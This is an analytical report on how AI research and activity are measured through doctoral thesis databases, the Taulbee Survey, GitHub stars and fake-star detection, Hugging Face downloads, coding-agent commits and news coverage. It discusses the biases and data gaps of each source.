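Historians have used theses to trace how computer science became a separate subject in France. In *Mesurer une discipline émergente* ("Measuring an emerging discipline"), a paper he labels provisional, Mounier-Kuhn (2018) listed nearly 900 French computing doctorates from 1956 to 1973. When several students at one university wrote on related subjects within a few years, he took it as a sign of a shared project. Students at Grenoble, for example, wrote a series of theses on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. In Marseille in the early 1970s, at least three theses dealt with automated theorem proving, then a branch of AI. Alain Colmerauer, who championed the subject there, also helped create Prolog, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades.

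The list also shows links with industry, because some students wrote theses on projects at IBM and the French computer maker Bull. Mounier-Kuhn estimated from the students' first names that about 10% were women.

A count of doctorates leaves out people who never finished one. Jean-Jacques Duby began a thesis in logic in 1961, became interested in Lisp, an early AI language, and left for IBM without finishing. By 1967 he was running the company's research centre in Grenoble, and he later became a professor.

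Analysts can also build family trees by linking students to their supervisors, and those supervisors to their own. Gaps or errors in the data carry over into the trees. When Mounier-Kuhn checked the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which relies partly on information from its users, it listed 1,246 academic descendants for the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions but only four students for Joseph Pérès, leaving out at least one other whom Mounier-Kuhn knew of.

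For recent decades, *theses.fr*, the French national catalogue, makes this work easier. *Exploring the corpus of doctoral theses*, by Abes, the agency that runs the catalogue, counts 873,000 people connected with the theses as authors, supervisors, reviewers or examiners. *Doctoral Theses in France (1985-2025)* describes a dataset that links theses, people and institutions, which lets researchers study supervision and examining panels as networks.

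### The main databases and their gaps

| Database | What it holds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ProQuest Dissertations & Theses Global | Over 5 million doctoral and master's theses from many countries (2021) | Incomplete coverage; many records lack a department |
| theses.fr | 455,697 doctoral theses defended in France since 1985, and 77,900 in preparation (August 2024) | Restricted access to some texts; incomplete list of theses in preparation |
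| National Thesis Center, Türkiye | The country's master's and doctoral theses | Two degree levels that analysts often combine |
| EThOS | Over 650,000 records of British doctoral theses | No full texts; a backlog of missing records |

ProQuest sells access to its database of theses. In its brochure *Text and Data Mining with Dissertations*, a user from Virginia Tech calls the collection a representative sample of graduate research around the world. Daniel McFarland, a sociologist at Stanford, is more careful in the same brochure. He treats the database as a sample and weights it against an official count of all American doctorates. If the database held 80% of a year's engineering theses and 40% of its history theses, for example, each engineering thesis would count as 1.25 and each history thesis as 2.5. The weighting corrects for missing theses only if they resemble the ones in the database.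 It is also hard to apply to AI theses, because they come from many departments and nobody has a full count.

French universities must report every thesis that a student has defended, according to a leaflet from Abes (2013). This makes *theses.fr* unusually complete, but only from 1985. For earlier years, Mounier-Kuhn had to use Sudoc, a general library catalogue, where searching for one word can mislead. A 2008 search for "informatique", the French word for computer science, found about 60 theses from Toulouse for the period he studied but only about six each from Paris and Grenoble, although all three cities were leading centres. Toulouse had begun using the label by 1966, while in 1968 Grenoble still filed a thesis on programming languages under applied mathematics.

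### EThOS after the cyberattack

EThOS, the British Library's catalogue of doctoral theses, went offline in October 2023 after a cyberattack on the library. It is now back after an outage of about two years and eight months. The British Library's *E-Theses Online Service (EThOS) update* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, describes the new platform, and the University of Stirling's *EThOS is back!* (2026) confirmed the return five days later.

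Users could once download about 300,000 theses from EThOS itself, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Give PhD archive attention it deserves,’ British Library urged* (2026). The new version of EThOS holds only descriptions and, where possible, links to the universities' own repositories. More than 400,000 theses are free to download from those repositories, but an analyst who wants to mine the texts must collect them from each university separately.

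The outage did less harm to simple counts, because the British Library let people download the records as a spreadsheet while the site was down. But the library has added only about 14,000 records since the attack. France, which has a similar population, has averaged about 11,500 doctoral theses a year since 1985. At that rate, Britain would have produced about 30,000 during the outage, so more than half of the new theses may still be missing. Until the library clears the backlog, a chart of AI theses from EThOS will probably show a false drop after 2023.

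Britain also has no national rule that requires universities to deposit theses. Each university sets its own policy on how students submit them and who may read them (Gould, 2016). Students can often ask for an embargo, which keeps the text private for a time, for instance while they apply for a patent or prepare a book. Since 2024, France's *theses.fr* has had a reserved section where university and research staff can read restricted theses. Because many embargoes expire, full-text studies probably miss more theses from recent years than from earlier ones. They probably also miss a disproportionate share of theses written with companies.

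### AI in other departments

A thesis record that names a department can show where AI methods are spreading. In *Mining ETDs for Trends in Graduate Research* (2020), one of the largest attempts to track subjects this way, Ingram's team at Virginia Tech used about 1.3 million ProQuest theses from 2000 to 2018. Only about 600,000 of them had department data.

The team first used TF-IDF to find typical two- and three-word phrases. TF-IDF gives a high score to a phrase that is common in one document but rare in the rest. The method produced too many irrelevant phrases, so they switched to Wikifier, a program that matches terms in a text to Wikipedia articles, and counted how many theses in each department mentioned each term in four periods. Wikifier merges different names for the same thing, but it can't identify a technique that has no Wikipedia article, so it would tend to miss new AI methods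 in their first years.

"Machine learning", "big data" and "social networks" became more common over time in computer science theses. Computer science shared subjects such as "gene expression" and "T cell" with biology. Ingram had not expected most of the shared subjects to come from biology. The overlap suggests that computer science students were working on biological problems, which is hard to see in a count of AI papers.

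ProQuest's claim that the variety of subjects in computer science "expanded exponentially" is less certain. The four periods last five, four, four and five years, and probably contain different numbers of theses. A period with more theses will usually contain more subjects, even if students' interests have not changed. Counting subjects in equal-sized samples of theses from each period would separate changes in students' interests from changes in the number of theses.

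### Research in Türkiye

Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, so its figure of 760 AI dissertations for 2024 leaves out theses that have no English record. National thesis catalogues are a better source for those theses. Türkiye's records usually include abstracts in both Turkish and English.

*Türkiye'nin Bilgisayar Mühendisliği Lisansüstü Araştırma Ortamının Bilimmetrik Haritalaması* (2025) found about 90 topics in 12,778 Turkish computer engineering theses from 1984 to 2024. The study mainly used BERTopic, which groups texts with similar meanings, and compared the results with LDA and TF-IDF. The number of theses rose quickly after 2015 as universities opened more graduate programmes. Cybersecurity, blockchain, medical imaging and AI for agriculture quickly became popular. A national catalogue can show work on subjects such as farming, where a student may be studying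 local crops and have little reason to write for an international conference.

The study found that 33.6% of the theses, or about 4,300, did not fit any main topic well, and suggests that they may be unconventional work. Some may be, but BERTopic normally leaves some documents ungrouped. A thesis could be left over because its abstract is short or its subject falls between two groups, and a different setting would probably change the share. Someone would need to read a sample of these theses before calling them unusual.

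The study combines master's and doctoral theses, although it found that doctoral students worked more on theory, such as optimisation and privacy, while master's students built things like face recognition systems, mobile apps and smart homes. If universities expand their master's programmes faster than their doctoral ones, the combined chart will show a move towards practical subjects even if neither group has changed its interests.

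Another thesis, *Türkiye'de Bilgisayar Mühendisliği ve Bilgisayar Bilimleri Yüksek Lisans Programlarındaki Araştırma Eğilimlerinin* (2025), avoids this problem by covering only master's theses, 6,174 of them in computer engineering and computer science from 2020 to 2024. That is nearly half as many as the other study found in 41 years, so recent master's work probably strongly influences the topics in the longer series.

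The thesis compared LDA, BERTopic and Top2Vec, which works much like BERTopic. LDA and BERTopic had the best coherence scores. LDA also had the best perplexity, but this is a weak reason to prefer it because the other two methods are not built to predict words.

The leading subjects changed every year:

| Year | Leading subjects of master's theses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Data analysis and software applications |
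| 2021 | Machine learning |
| 2022 | Image processing and machine learning |
| 2023 | Machine learning and algorithm theory |
| 2024 | Artificial intelligence and natural language processing |

The rise of language processing in 2024 is plausible, because a master's student could have chosen the subject after ChatGPT's release. The move from "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" is less informative because most current AI is machine learning. The change may only reflect students' choice of words or the analyst's name for a group.

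### Studies of a few dozen theses

Many studies of theses are much smaller. Mert (2026), in *Türkiye'de yapay zeka ve işletme alanında yazılan lisansüstü tezlerin bibliyometrik analizi*, searched the same Turkish catalogue by keyword for theses on AI and business and found 65 from 2008 to 2026. Mert reports that their number rose markedly in recent years and that 63% used quantitative methods.

These are reasonable descriptions of 65 documents, but they are weak evidence of a trend. There are only three to four theses a year on average, so one professor with several students could produce an apparent boom. Each thesis also accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of any share. The keyword search probably missed some relevant theses, and the last year is incomplete because Mert submitted the study at the start of July 2026.

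Noteboom, Seru and Surles (2026), in *Doctoral Education in Times of Transformation*, studied 94 doctoral abstracts on information systems from one university, dated 2006 to 2025. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to extract 20 keywords from each abstract, then checked and standardised the keywords by hand. Keywords that appeared together formed a network with eight groups, including one on advanced AI and another on how people and organisations adopt it. The up to 1,880 keywords came from only 94 students, or fewer than five a year, so the team limits its findings to that university.

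Limited access partly explains these small samples. Montgomery, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling crisis in globalised higher education*, note that earlier researchers often used only theses from their own university or asked former students for copies. Working with the British Library, they built an AI search tool for about 637,000 theses in EThOS. It groups theses by meaning and summarises their full texts. About half of the people who complete doctorates in Britain come from abroad, so the collection also contains local knowledge about many other countries. But the tool did not separate theses by date, university or discipline, so it could find work on a subject but not show whether that work was growing.

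### Asking departments instead

Every autumn, for the Taulbee Survey, a North American association for computing research asks departments of computer science, computer engineering and information how many doctorates they awarded, in which specialties, and where the graduates went to work. The survey dates from 1974 and counts doctorates from the departments' answers rather than from documents.

Siek and Batten (2025) report in *Taulbee Survey 2024* that 2,352 doctorates were awarded in the academic year 2023–24, 545 of them in AI and machine learning. Departments gave no specialty for another 545 graduates. AI's share is 23% of all graduates but 30% of those with a known specialty. Robotics and computer vision form a separate category with 107 graduates, and adding them raises the 30% to 36%.

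This survey shows how incomplete OpenAlex is. OpenAlex lists 760 AI dissertations worldwide for 2024. The survey found almost three-quarters as many, 545, even though only half of the 314 departments that received it answered, and all of them were in the United States and Canada. The two figures cover slightly different months, but this can't explain why they are so close.

The survey also records jobs, which a thesis catalogue normally does not. Of the 497 new AI doctorates whose employment the departments knew, 308 (62%) went into industry and 160 (32%) into academic posts. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, that all the growth went to academia, and that industry's share stayed flat. The last two claims can't both be exactly right, because industry's share would have fallen if it had taken none of the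 extra graduates.

According to Our World in Data's *Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (2024), an earlier version of Stanford HAI's series drew on the Taulbee Survey and left out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in "other" work. The same exclusion would remove 19 of the 545 AI graduates in the 2024 survey.

The biggest weakness of the survey is that different departments answer each year. The total fell by 6.5%, from 2,352 doctorates in 2023–24 to 2,198 in 2024–25, but the number of departments reporting doctorates also fell, from 153 to 109. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* therefore bases most trends on departments that have answered every year since 2020. The 63 departments in this group for doctoral programmes awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2024–25, up 16.1% from 1,164 the year before. The fixed group gives the better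 estimate of growth, although it favours large departments. About 24% of its members have more than 100 staff, compared with 15% of all departments that answered.

The response rate is also misleading. It rose from 50% to 62% because the association invited 226 departments instead of 314. The number of departments that answered fell from 157 to 141.

AI degrees could cause another gap in future. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that only four of 136 departments ran their own separate AI doctorate in 2025, and five more were planning one. Of 53 departments asked whether they included AI doctorates in their survey answers, 44 said no. Most of them probably had none to include, but if separate AI programmes spread, departments could leave out the graduates who matter most for this count.

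The survey also doesn't cover biology, medicine or business departments, so it misses students who apply AI there. Analysts can find these students in thesis catalogues, which makes the catalogues better for seeing where AI is spreading. The survey is better for counting the AI specialists that computing departments train.

### Topics that students chose years earlier

Noteboom and her co-authors describe a "structural timing mismatch" in doctoral research, because digital technologies spread faster than the several years it takes to complete a thesis. The 2025 thesis count therefore still mostly reflects subjects that students chose before ChatGPT existed.

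The number of theses also depends on decisions made years earlier. The Computing Research Association attributes the record number of doctorates in 2025 to the large number of students departments admitted between 2020 and 2022. In the fixed group of departments it tracks, the number of new computer science students fell by 15.6% between the 2021 peak and 2025. Doctorates could therefore start falling within a few years even if interest in AI keeps growing.

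Mounier-Kuhn found the same kind of delay in the 1960s. French universities created a master's degree in computer science in 1966, and the number of computing doctorates peaked in 1970, when the first of those students were finishing their theses. It fell sharply in 1972. To find out whether students had lost interest in computing, he counted all the theses that the library catalogue labelled as science. The total had fallen 25%, from 1,449 in 1969 to 1,085 in 1971, so computing was part of a wider slump. He suggests budget cuts or the reorganisation of universities after the protests of 1968 as possible causes.

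Events outside research still affect thesis totals. The number of French doctorates rose by 9.6% in 2023 as students caught up after the pandemic, then fell by 3.0% in 2024, according to figures from Université Paris Cité. A chart of French AI theses would probably show the same rise and fall, and dividing each year's count by the total number of theses that year would remove most of it.

Counting master's and doctoral theses together makes it harder to correct for the delay between choosing a subject and finishing a thesis. Master's students often finish within two years, while doctoral students may need four or more, so the average delay gets shorter as the share of master's theses grows. An analyst who charts the two separately can shift each line back by its own typical delay.

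The theses in preparation on *theses.fr* avoid much of this problem because they show subjects while students are still working on them. The site listed 77,900 in 2024, equal to several years of finished French theses. But universities could choose whether to report them, according to the 2013 leaflet from Abes, so an increase in AI theses in preparation could mean that more universities had started to report theirs. Some of the students will also never finish.

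## What do counts of open-source projects, stars and downloads measure?

Code repositories go online with little delay and without review, so a count of them is up to date but takes in almost anything.

Without a review to rely on, analysts look at what other people do with a project. On GitHub, users can star a project or fork it, which makes a copy they can change. OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, uses stars to measure popularity and forks to measure impact, according to its method note *GitHub data*. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models and datasets, analysts count downloads. None of these figures proves that anyone used the project.

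### How GitHub selects AI projects

GitHub works with researchers from Harvard Business School and Microsoft to select the AI projects for Stanford HAI's survey. According to Stanford HAI, they start with the topic labels that owners attach to their projects and add related keywords such as "deep learning". They also include any project that depends on one of seven Python libraries (packages of ready-made code): PyTorch, TensorFlow, OpenAI, Transformers, XGBoost, scikit-learn and SciPy.

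The library rule finds projects whose owners never added a label, but it also includes projects that have little to do with AI research. SciPy is a general toolkit for scientific calculation, so a program that fits a curve to laboratory measurements could count as an AI project. The OpenAI library sends requests to OpenAI's models, so a simple chatbot counts the same as a new training method. As with patents and papers, the total combines projects that develop AI with projects that use it.

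OECD.AI also gets its list of projects from GitHub, but its note describes selecting them only by label, using 439 labels from an earlier study plus "machine learning", "deep learning" and "artificial intelligence". GitHub suggests labels automatically, but a suggested label appears only if the project's owner confirms it. A list based on labels alone probably misses many small projects whose owners never labelled them.

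### The ten-star threshold

GitHub had 5.58 million AI projects in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011 and 23.7% more than a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. Most are personal or experimental, and only 206,880, or about one in 27, have ten or more stars. The two counts have grown along similar paths, so including only projects with ten or more stars changes the measured size of the field much more than the trend.

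The ten-star threshold slightly undercounts recent projects, though. A project that went online in December 2025 had only weeks to collect ten stars, and some of that year's projects will pass the threshold later. The count of all projects does not have this problem.

Among AI projects with ten or more stars, the American share fell from nearly 80% in 2011, when there were very few, to 31.7% in 2025. American projects still have far more stars than those of any other area.

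| Area | Share of AI projects with ten or more stars, 2025 | Share of all stars on these projects | Stars per project, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.7% | 43.0% | 1.4 times |
| Rest of the world | 27.6% | 21.9% | 0.8 times |
| Europe | 24.5% | 18.6% | 0.8 times |
| China | 11.0% | 12.9% | 1.2 times |
| India | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.7 times |

The last two columns come from dividing up Stanford HAI's cumulative totals, which include 30 million stars for American projects. Cumulative totals favour older projects, which have had longer to collect stars, and Americans owned a larger share of the older projects. Comparing only the stars that users gave in 2025 would measure current interest more fairly. The annual number of new stars rose 30%, from 14 million in 2023 to 18.2 million in 2025, while the number of projects grew by almost a quarter in 2025 alone, so attention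 is probably spread more thinly than before.

### Where the developers are

For most countries, Stanford HAI assigns a project to the place where its owner usually connected to GitHub that year, based on IP addresses. Earlier editions of the survey did the same for China and Hong Kong. Many developers there use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else, so a Shanghai programmer's project could be counted as American. For China and Hong Kong, the 2026 edition instead uses the location on the owner's profile.

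Using profiles is an improvement, but some people leave the location blank, and others forget to change it when they move. The new method also changes China's share even if nobody has moved, so comparing a figure from an earlier edition with one from 2026 could show a false jump or drop. Under both methods, Stanford HAI leaves out the Chinese hosting sites Gitee and GitCode.

OECD.AI divides each project among its contributors' countries in proportion to their commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. A project with one commit each from France, the United States and Pakistan gives each country a third. OECD.AI looks for a contributor's country in their profile, then in the ending of their email address, such as ".fr". It assumes that the owner did all the work on a project with no stars or forks, which was true of 88% of such projects in a sample of 10,000 repositories.

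These steps located only 33.1% of contributions in 2025, down from 55% in 2018. OECD.AI divides the rest among countries in the same proportions as the located ones. If a project has 100 commits, with 20 from the United States, 10 from India and 70 with no known location, the United States is credited with two-thirds of the project, even if most of the 70 came from Brazil. The estimates are reliable only if the contributions with no known location come from each country in the same proportions as the located ones.

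OECD.AI also dates a project by the year its owner created it. A 2025 commit to a project created in 2018 affects the figures for 2018, so a country's share in past years can keep changing.

### Fake stars

Some investors treat star counts as a sign that a start-up's product is worth backing, and some programmers want impressive profiles when they apply for jobs. That has created a market for stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes merchants who sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and projects that offer gifts for stars, as the database OceanBase did. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

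The team built StarScout, a program that searches GitHub's public activity records, which contain 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for throwaway accounts that star one project and do almost nothing else. It also looks for coordinated groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects, in which each project receives stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants who sell stars and promise quick delivery will find that pattern hard to avoid. Throwaway accounts gave 1.06 million of the suspected fake stars, and coordinated groups gave 4.93 million.

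Real users can behave in these ways too, and fake accounts also star popular projects as camouflage. The team therefore kept only projects where, in at least one month, more than 50 stars were fake and these made up more than half of that month's total. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars the project had ever received. This left 18,617 projects, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The six million in the title is the figure before this filter, so it includes stars on projects that probably never bought any.

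Two checks suggest that the filtered list is mostly right. StarScout found 81% of the 847 projects in a known malware network that used fake stars. By January 2025, 90% of the projects on the list had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were mainly meant to spread malware. The team read 580 of the 1,783 that survived and classified 131 as spam or phishing. AI projects were the next largest group, with 96, or 16.6%. Many of these held the code for academic papers or belonged to start-ups building products on language models. AI projects were the largest group, at 32%, among the 78 projects that had reached GitHub's trending page.

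Fake-star campaigns have little effect on the count of AI projects. In a random sample of the other surviving projects, 15% were about AI, which implies fewer than 300 surviving AI projects with fake-star campaigns. Stanford HAI's count of AI projects with ten or more stars is about 700 times as large. However, StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it can't detect someone who asks ten friends to star a project to get it over the ten-star threshold.

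Rankings of fast-rising projects are more vulnerable to fake stars than total star counts are. In July 2024, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign, although fake stars made up only about 1% of all stars over the whole period.

Buying stars does not seem to attract real ones for long. He and colleagues used a regression to compare each project's real stars with the real and fake stars it had received in earlier months. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. The same increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and about 0.04% fewer from the third month. The team warns that this does not prove cause and effect, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and run a project that few people want.

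Even genuine stars are a weak sign of use. Earlier studies that the team cites found that star counts don't correlate closely with downloads or installations. Whether other software depends on a project is a better sign, and it is harder to fake. Of the 738 packages linked to projects with fake-star campaigns, 70% had no other packages depending on them.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

Downloads seem to reflect use better than stars do, but software makes many of them automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

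Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, worked with Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They cleaned the data in three steps:

1. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day.
2. They removed models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models but kept 97.6% of all downloads.
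3. For most comparisons over time, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models long after better ones have come out.

The last step assumes that people rarely choose older models. That's reasonable for language models, which improve quickly, but the step removes some real users, such as a hospital that tested a model in 2022 and still relies on it.

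Cleaning the data can change the results a great deal. Longpre and colleagues report that models for classifying text or turning it into embeddings received 22.9% of downloads in 2025, and text generators 20.3%. Stanford HAI, using data from the same team, puts the shares at 2.7% and 42.5%. Both sets of figures cover the most downloaded models, so the difference probably comes mostly from the one-year rule, which removes old text classifiers that automated software still uses widely.

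The finding that attracted most interest was that China had overtaken the United States for the first time in downloads of new models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Over the whole period, the American share was 27.5% and the Chinese share 6.3%. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

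But 57.6% of the recent downloads went to models from individual users or international online groups, which the team did not assign to any country. It left out individuals' locations to protect their privacy. The gap between China and the United States, 1.3 percentage points, is small compared with this unassigned share. The largest single developer on the recent list, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently. The ranking counts downloads of its versions of Chinese or American models as the group's own. Longpre and colleagues can trace such versions back to the original model and credit its developer instead, as they do in their charts of shares over time.

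The repackagers are part of a wider shift in downloads from companies to individuals and online communities. Companies received 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a few very large models account for most of the increase in the average, and the typical download is still small.

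Hugging Face covers only models that developers allow people to download. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an online service instead, so these figures do not include their users. Longpre and colleagues describe downloads as an imperfect proxy that is better for broad trends than for exact shares.

### Code written by AI agents

Developers now give much of their programming to AI agents, which write the code and save it to the project as commits. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), records new highs for commits and for pushes, which upload commits to the site. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier.

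Agents also open many pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These rounded figures imply that other pull requests also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Programmers may have become much busier in six months, but agents also likely drafted some of these pull requests without GitHub recording it.

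Agents' work is hard to find because agents leave different traces. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for accounts that belong to an agent, standard phrases in commit messages, tags that developers add to their own names, and configuration files that tell an agent how to behave. The table shows some of their results for December 2024.

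| Agent | Commits found | Projects with the agent's configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | 385,668 | 318,745 |
| Aider | 25,215 | 4 |
| GitHub Copilot | Almost none | 92,276 |
| Cursor | 0 | 28,909 |

Searching only for configuration files would miss Aider almost completely, and searching only commits would miss Cursor. Looking up the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits by October 2025. Also searching commit messages for identifying phrases raised the total to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of them.

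Counts of pull requests give different results from counts of commits. OpenAI's Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent in a separate dataset, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. A count based on pull requests would also miss 79% of the projects whose commits show that they use Claude Code. Agents found through pull requests seem mostly to build new features, while those found through commits seem mostly to do maintenance. A researcher who used only one of these sources could mistake this for a difference between the agents themselves.

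Even the larger totals are too low. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used GitHub data to find commits with a line listing Claude as a co-author, which Claude Code adds automatically. It found 7.79 million over 13 months, nearly nine times the 886,122 that Khosravani and Mockus found in their archive's April 2026 edition. The archive's total had risen by only 4% since October 2025, while use of agents was growing quickly, so the archive had probably not yet collected most of the recent commits. Both studies also miss any commit from which a developer removed the line.

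Coding agents make commits a worse measure of human effort. OECD.AI divides credit for shared projects by commits, so a developer whose agent makes 50 small commits gets ten times the credit of a colleague who makes five large ones by hand. If programmers in one country adopt agents sooner, that country's share will rise even if its programmers contribute no more ideas.

Agents may also increase the number of projects. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the start or after years of development. Some of the projects that began with an agent might not exist without one. Using an agent doesn't make a project an AI project under GitHub's rules, which depend on labels and libraries, but agents make AI projects easier to build. Stanford HAI's figures stop in 2025, before the steep rise in pull requests from agents, so a jump in its next count would be weak evidence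 that more people had started working on AI.

Counting authors instead of commits gives a much better idea of how many people were using the tool, although it still leaves out those who removed the line. The 7.79 million Claude commits came from 185,517 authors, or about 42 commits each.

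## What does the volume of news about AI track?

News follows public attention, so the number of articles can jump when research has hardly changed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that a group of news websites published an average of 132 articles a month on AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterwards. Google searches rose at the same time, but AI research is unlikely to have grown sixfold in a few weeks.

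Attention is still worth measuring because the amount of coverage influences what people consider important, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. Kwak, An and Ahn (2020), in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*, give the example of the Gulf crisis, where the amount of coverage was enough to explain how many Americans called it the country's most important problem. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons to follow attention to AI in particular. Public worries can lead to regulation, and expectations that far exceed what the technology can do tend to end in disappointment.

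### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz collected every article that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than 3 million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000. They used paragraphs rather than whole articles because a reader can usually judge a paragraph without seeing the rest of the article, while a reader who skims a whole article may miss the relevant passage.

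Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for its relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future, each on a five-point scale. They also marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs with low relevance scores, grouped the rest by article, and divided the number of AI articles each year by the total number of articles published that year.

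The share fell after 1987, when the field entered an "AI winter" of lost confidence, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz can't say why, but they note that neural networks were reviving at the time and that the newspaper had just run a front-page story about a meeting on AI's long-term effects.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The study found no shift from optimism to criticism, although *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes it as showing one. However, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and fears about jobs and ethics also grew. Hopes for AI in health care rose too, while complaints about slow progress declined from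 a peak in 1988.

The trend in fears about losing control rests on little data. The workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, and a mention counted if just one of three workers marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found a precision of 81%. The 100% recall they report was guaranteed, because they looked for missed paragraphs only among those that at least one worker had marked. Requiring two votes would have raised precision to 100% but lost 41% of the mentions.

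A similar rise appeared in comments on Reddit, a discussion site, between 2010 and 2015, which suggests that the worry was not peculiar to one newspaper's editors. However, the program that searched the comments had learned to recognize the worry from the *New York Times* paragraphs.

### Why studies disagree about tone

Later studies of American and British outlets reached different conclusions about whether coverage is positive. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of them. Chuan, Tsai and Cho studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but discussed the risks more specifically. Garvey and Maskal found mostly positive coverage between 1956 and 2018. Nguyen and Hekman found an increasingly critical tone in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and two technology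 publications.

Xian and colleagues then studied 24,827 English-language articles on generative AI from around the world and found that most were neutral and far more were positive than negative. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a cautious tone in three leading American dailies. Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found coverage much more negative in North America than in China, India and the Middle East.

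| Study | Outlets and period | Method | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | People rated paragraphs | Two to three optimistic articles for each pessimistic one |
| Xian and colleagues | 703 outlets, 2018–2023 | Trained model rated whole articles | 28% positive, 66% neutral, 6% negative |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American dailies | Content analysis | Cautious |
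| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions, 2022–2024 | Two language models rated whole articles | 33% negative in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |

The choice of outlets explains part of the disagreement. Xian and colleagues' collection contains 128 articles from the *New York Times* and 1,921 from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. PR Newswire and a similar service, Business Wire, together supplied about one article in eight. Both belong to the group of local and specialised American outlets, which had the most positive tone, scoring 0.15 higher than the national newspapers on a scale from −1 to 1. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar effect within newspapers, where articles were more positive when only a tool's developer or seller was talking about it.

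The years a study covers also affect the trend it finds. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, describes earlier work by Nguyen in which 47% of articles centred on AI discussed its risks. In that work, mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021 after a long rise, so a study that ended in 2019 would have shown only the rise.

Methods also differ in what they count as positive. Fast and Horvitz asked people whether a paragraph was optimistic about AI's future, and note that standard sentiment analysis does not measure this. A sentiment model scores the tone of the wording, so it might rate a report that AI finds cancers earlier as neutral or even negative, while a person would probably call the report optimistic. Xian and colleagues' model was trained on tweets and scored about 74% on a test made of tweets, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on newspaper prose.

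The unit of analysis can also change the result. Fast and Horvitz count an article as expressing a concern if even one paragraph does, so longer articles are more likely to count. A model that gives each article a single label might classify the same article as neutral.

For comparison, Piper and Pearman also rated articles that their search had returned but that were not about AI. Their model put the chance that a North American article was negative at 33.1% for AI and 40.8% for other subjects. North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage elsewhere, but less negative than other North American news. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles elsewhere to carry a cautionary message about AI, but this gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for the general difference in tone.

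The comparison articles all mentioned AI or matched the search by accident, so they are not a random sample of the news, and a different baseline could give a different result. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that most news articles about science are positive. If AI counts as a science story, its mostly positive coverage is typical of science news.

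### Copies, archives and press releases

A single agency report can appear in dozens of newspapers and on portals such as MSN, which republishes other outlets' work. Counting every copy helps show how many people could have read about AI, but overstates how much reporting journalists did. Xian and colleagues removed duplicates that shared a title, text and publisher, which probably left in most copies published by different newspapers.

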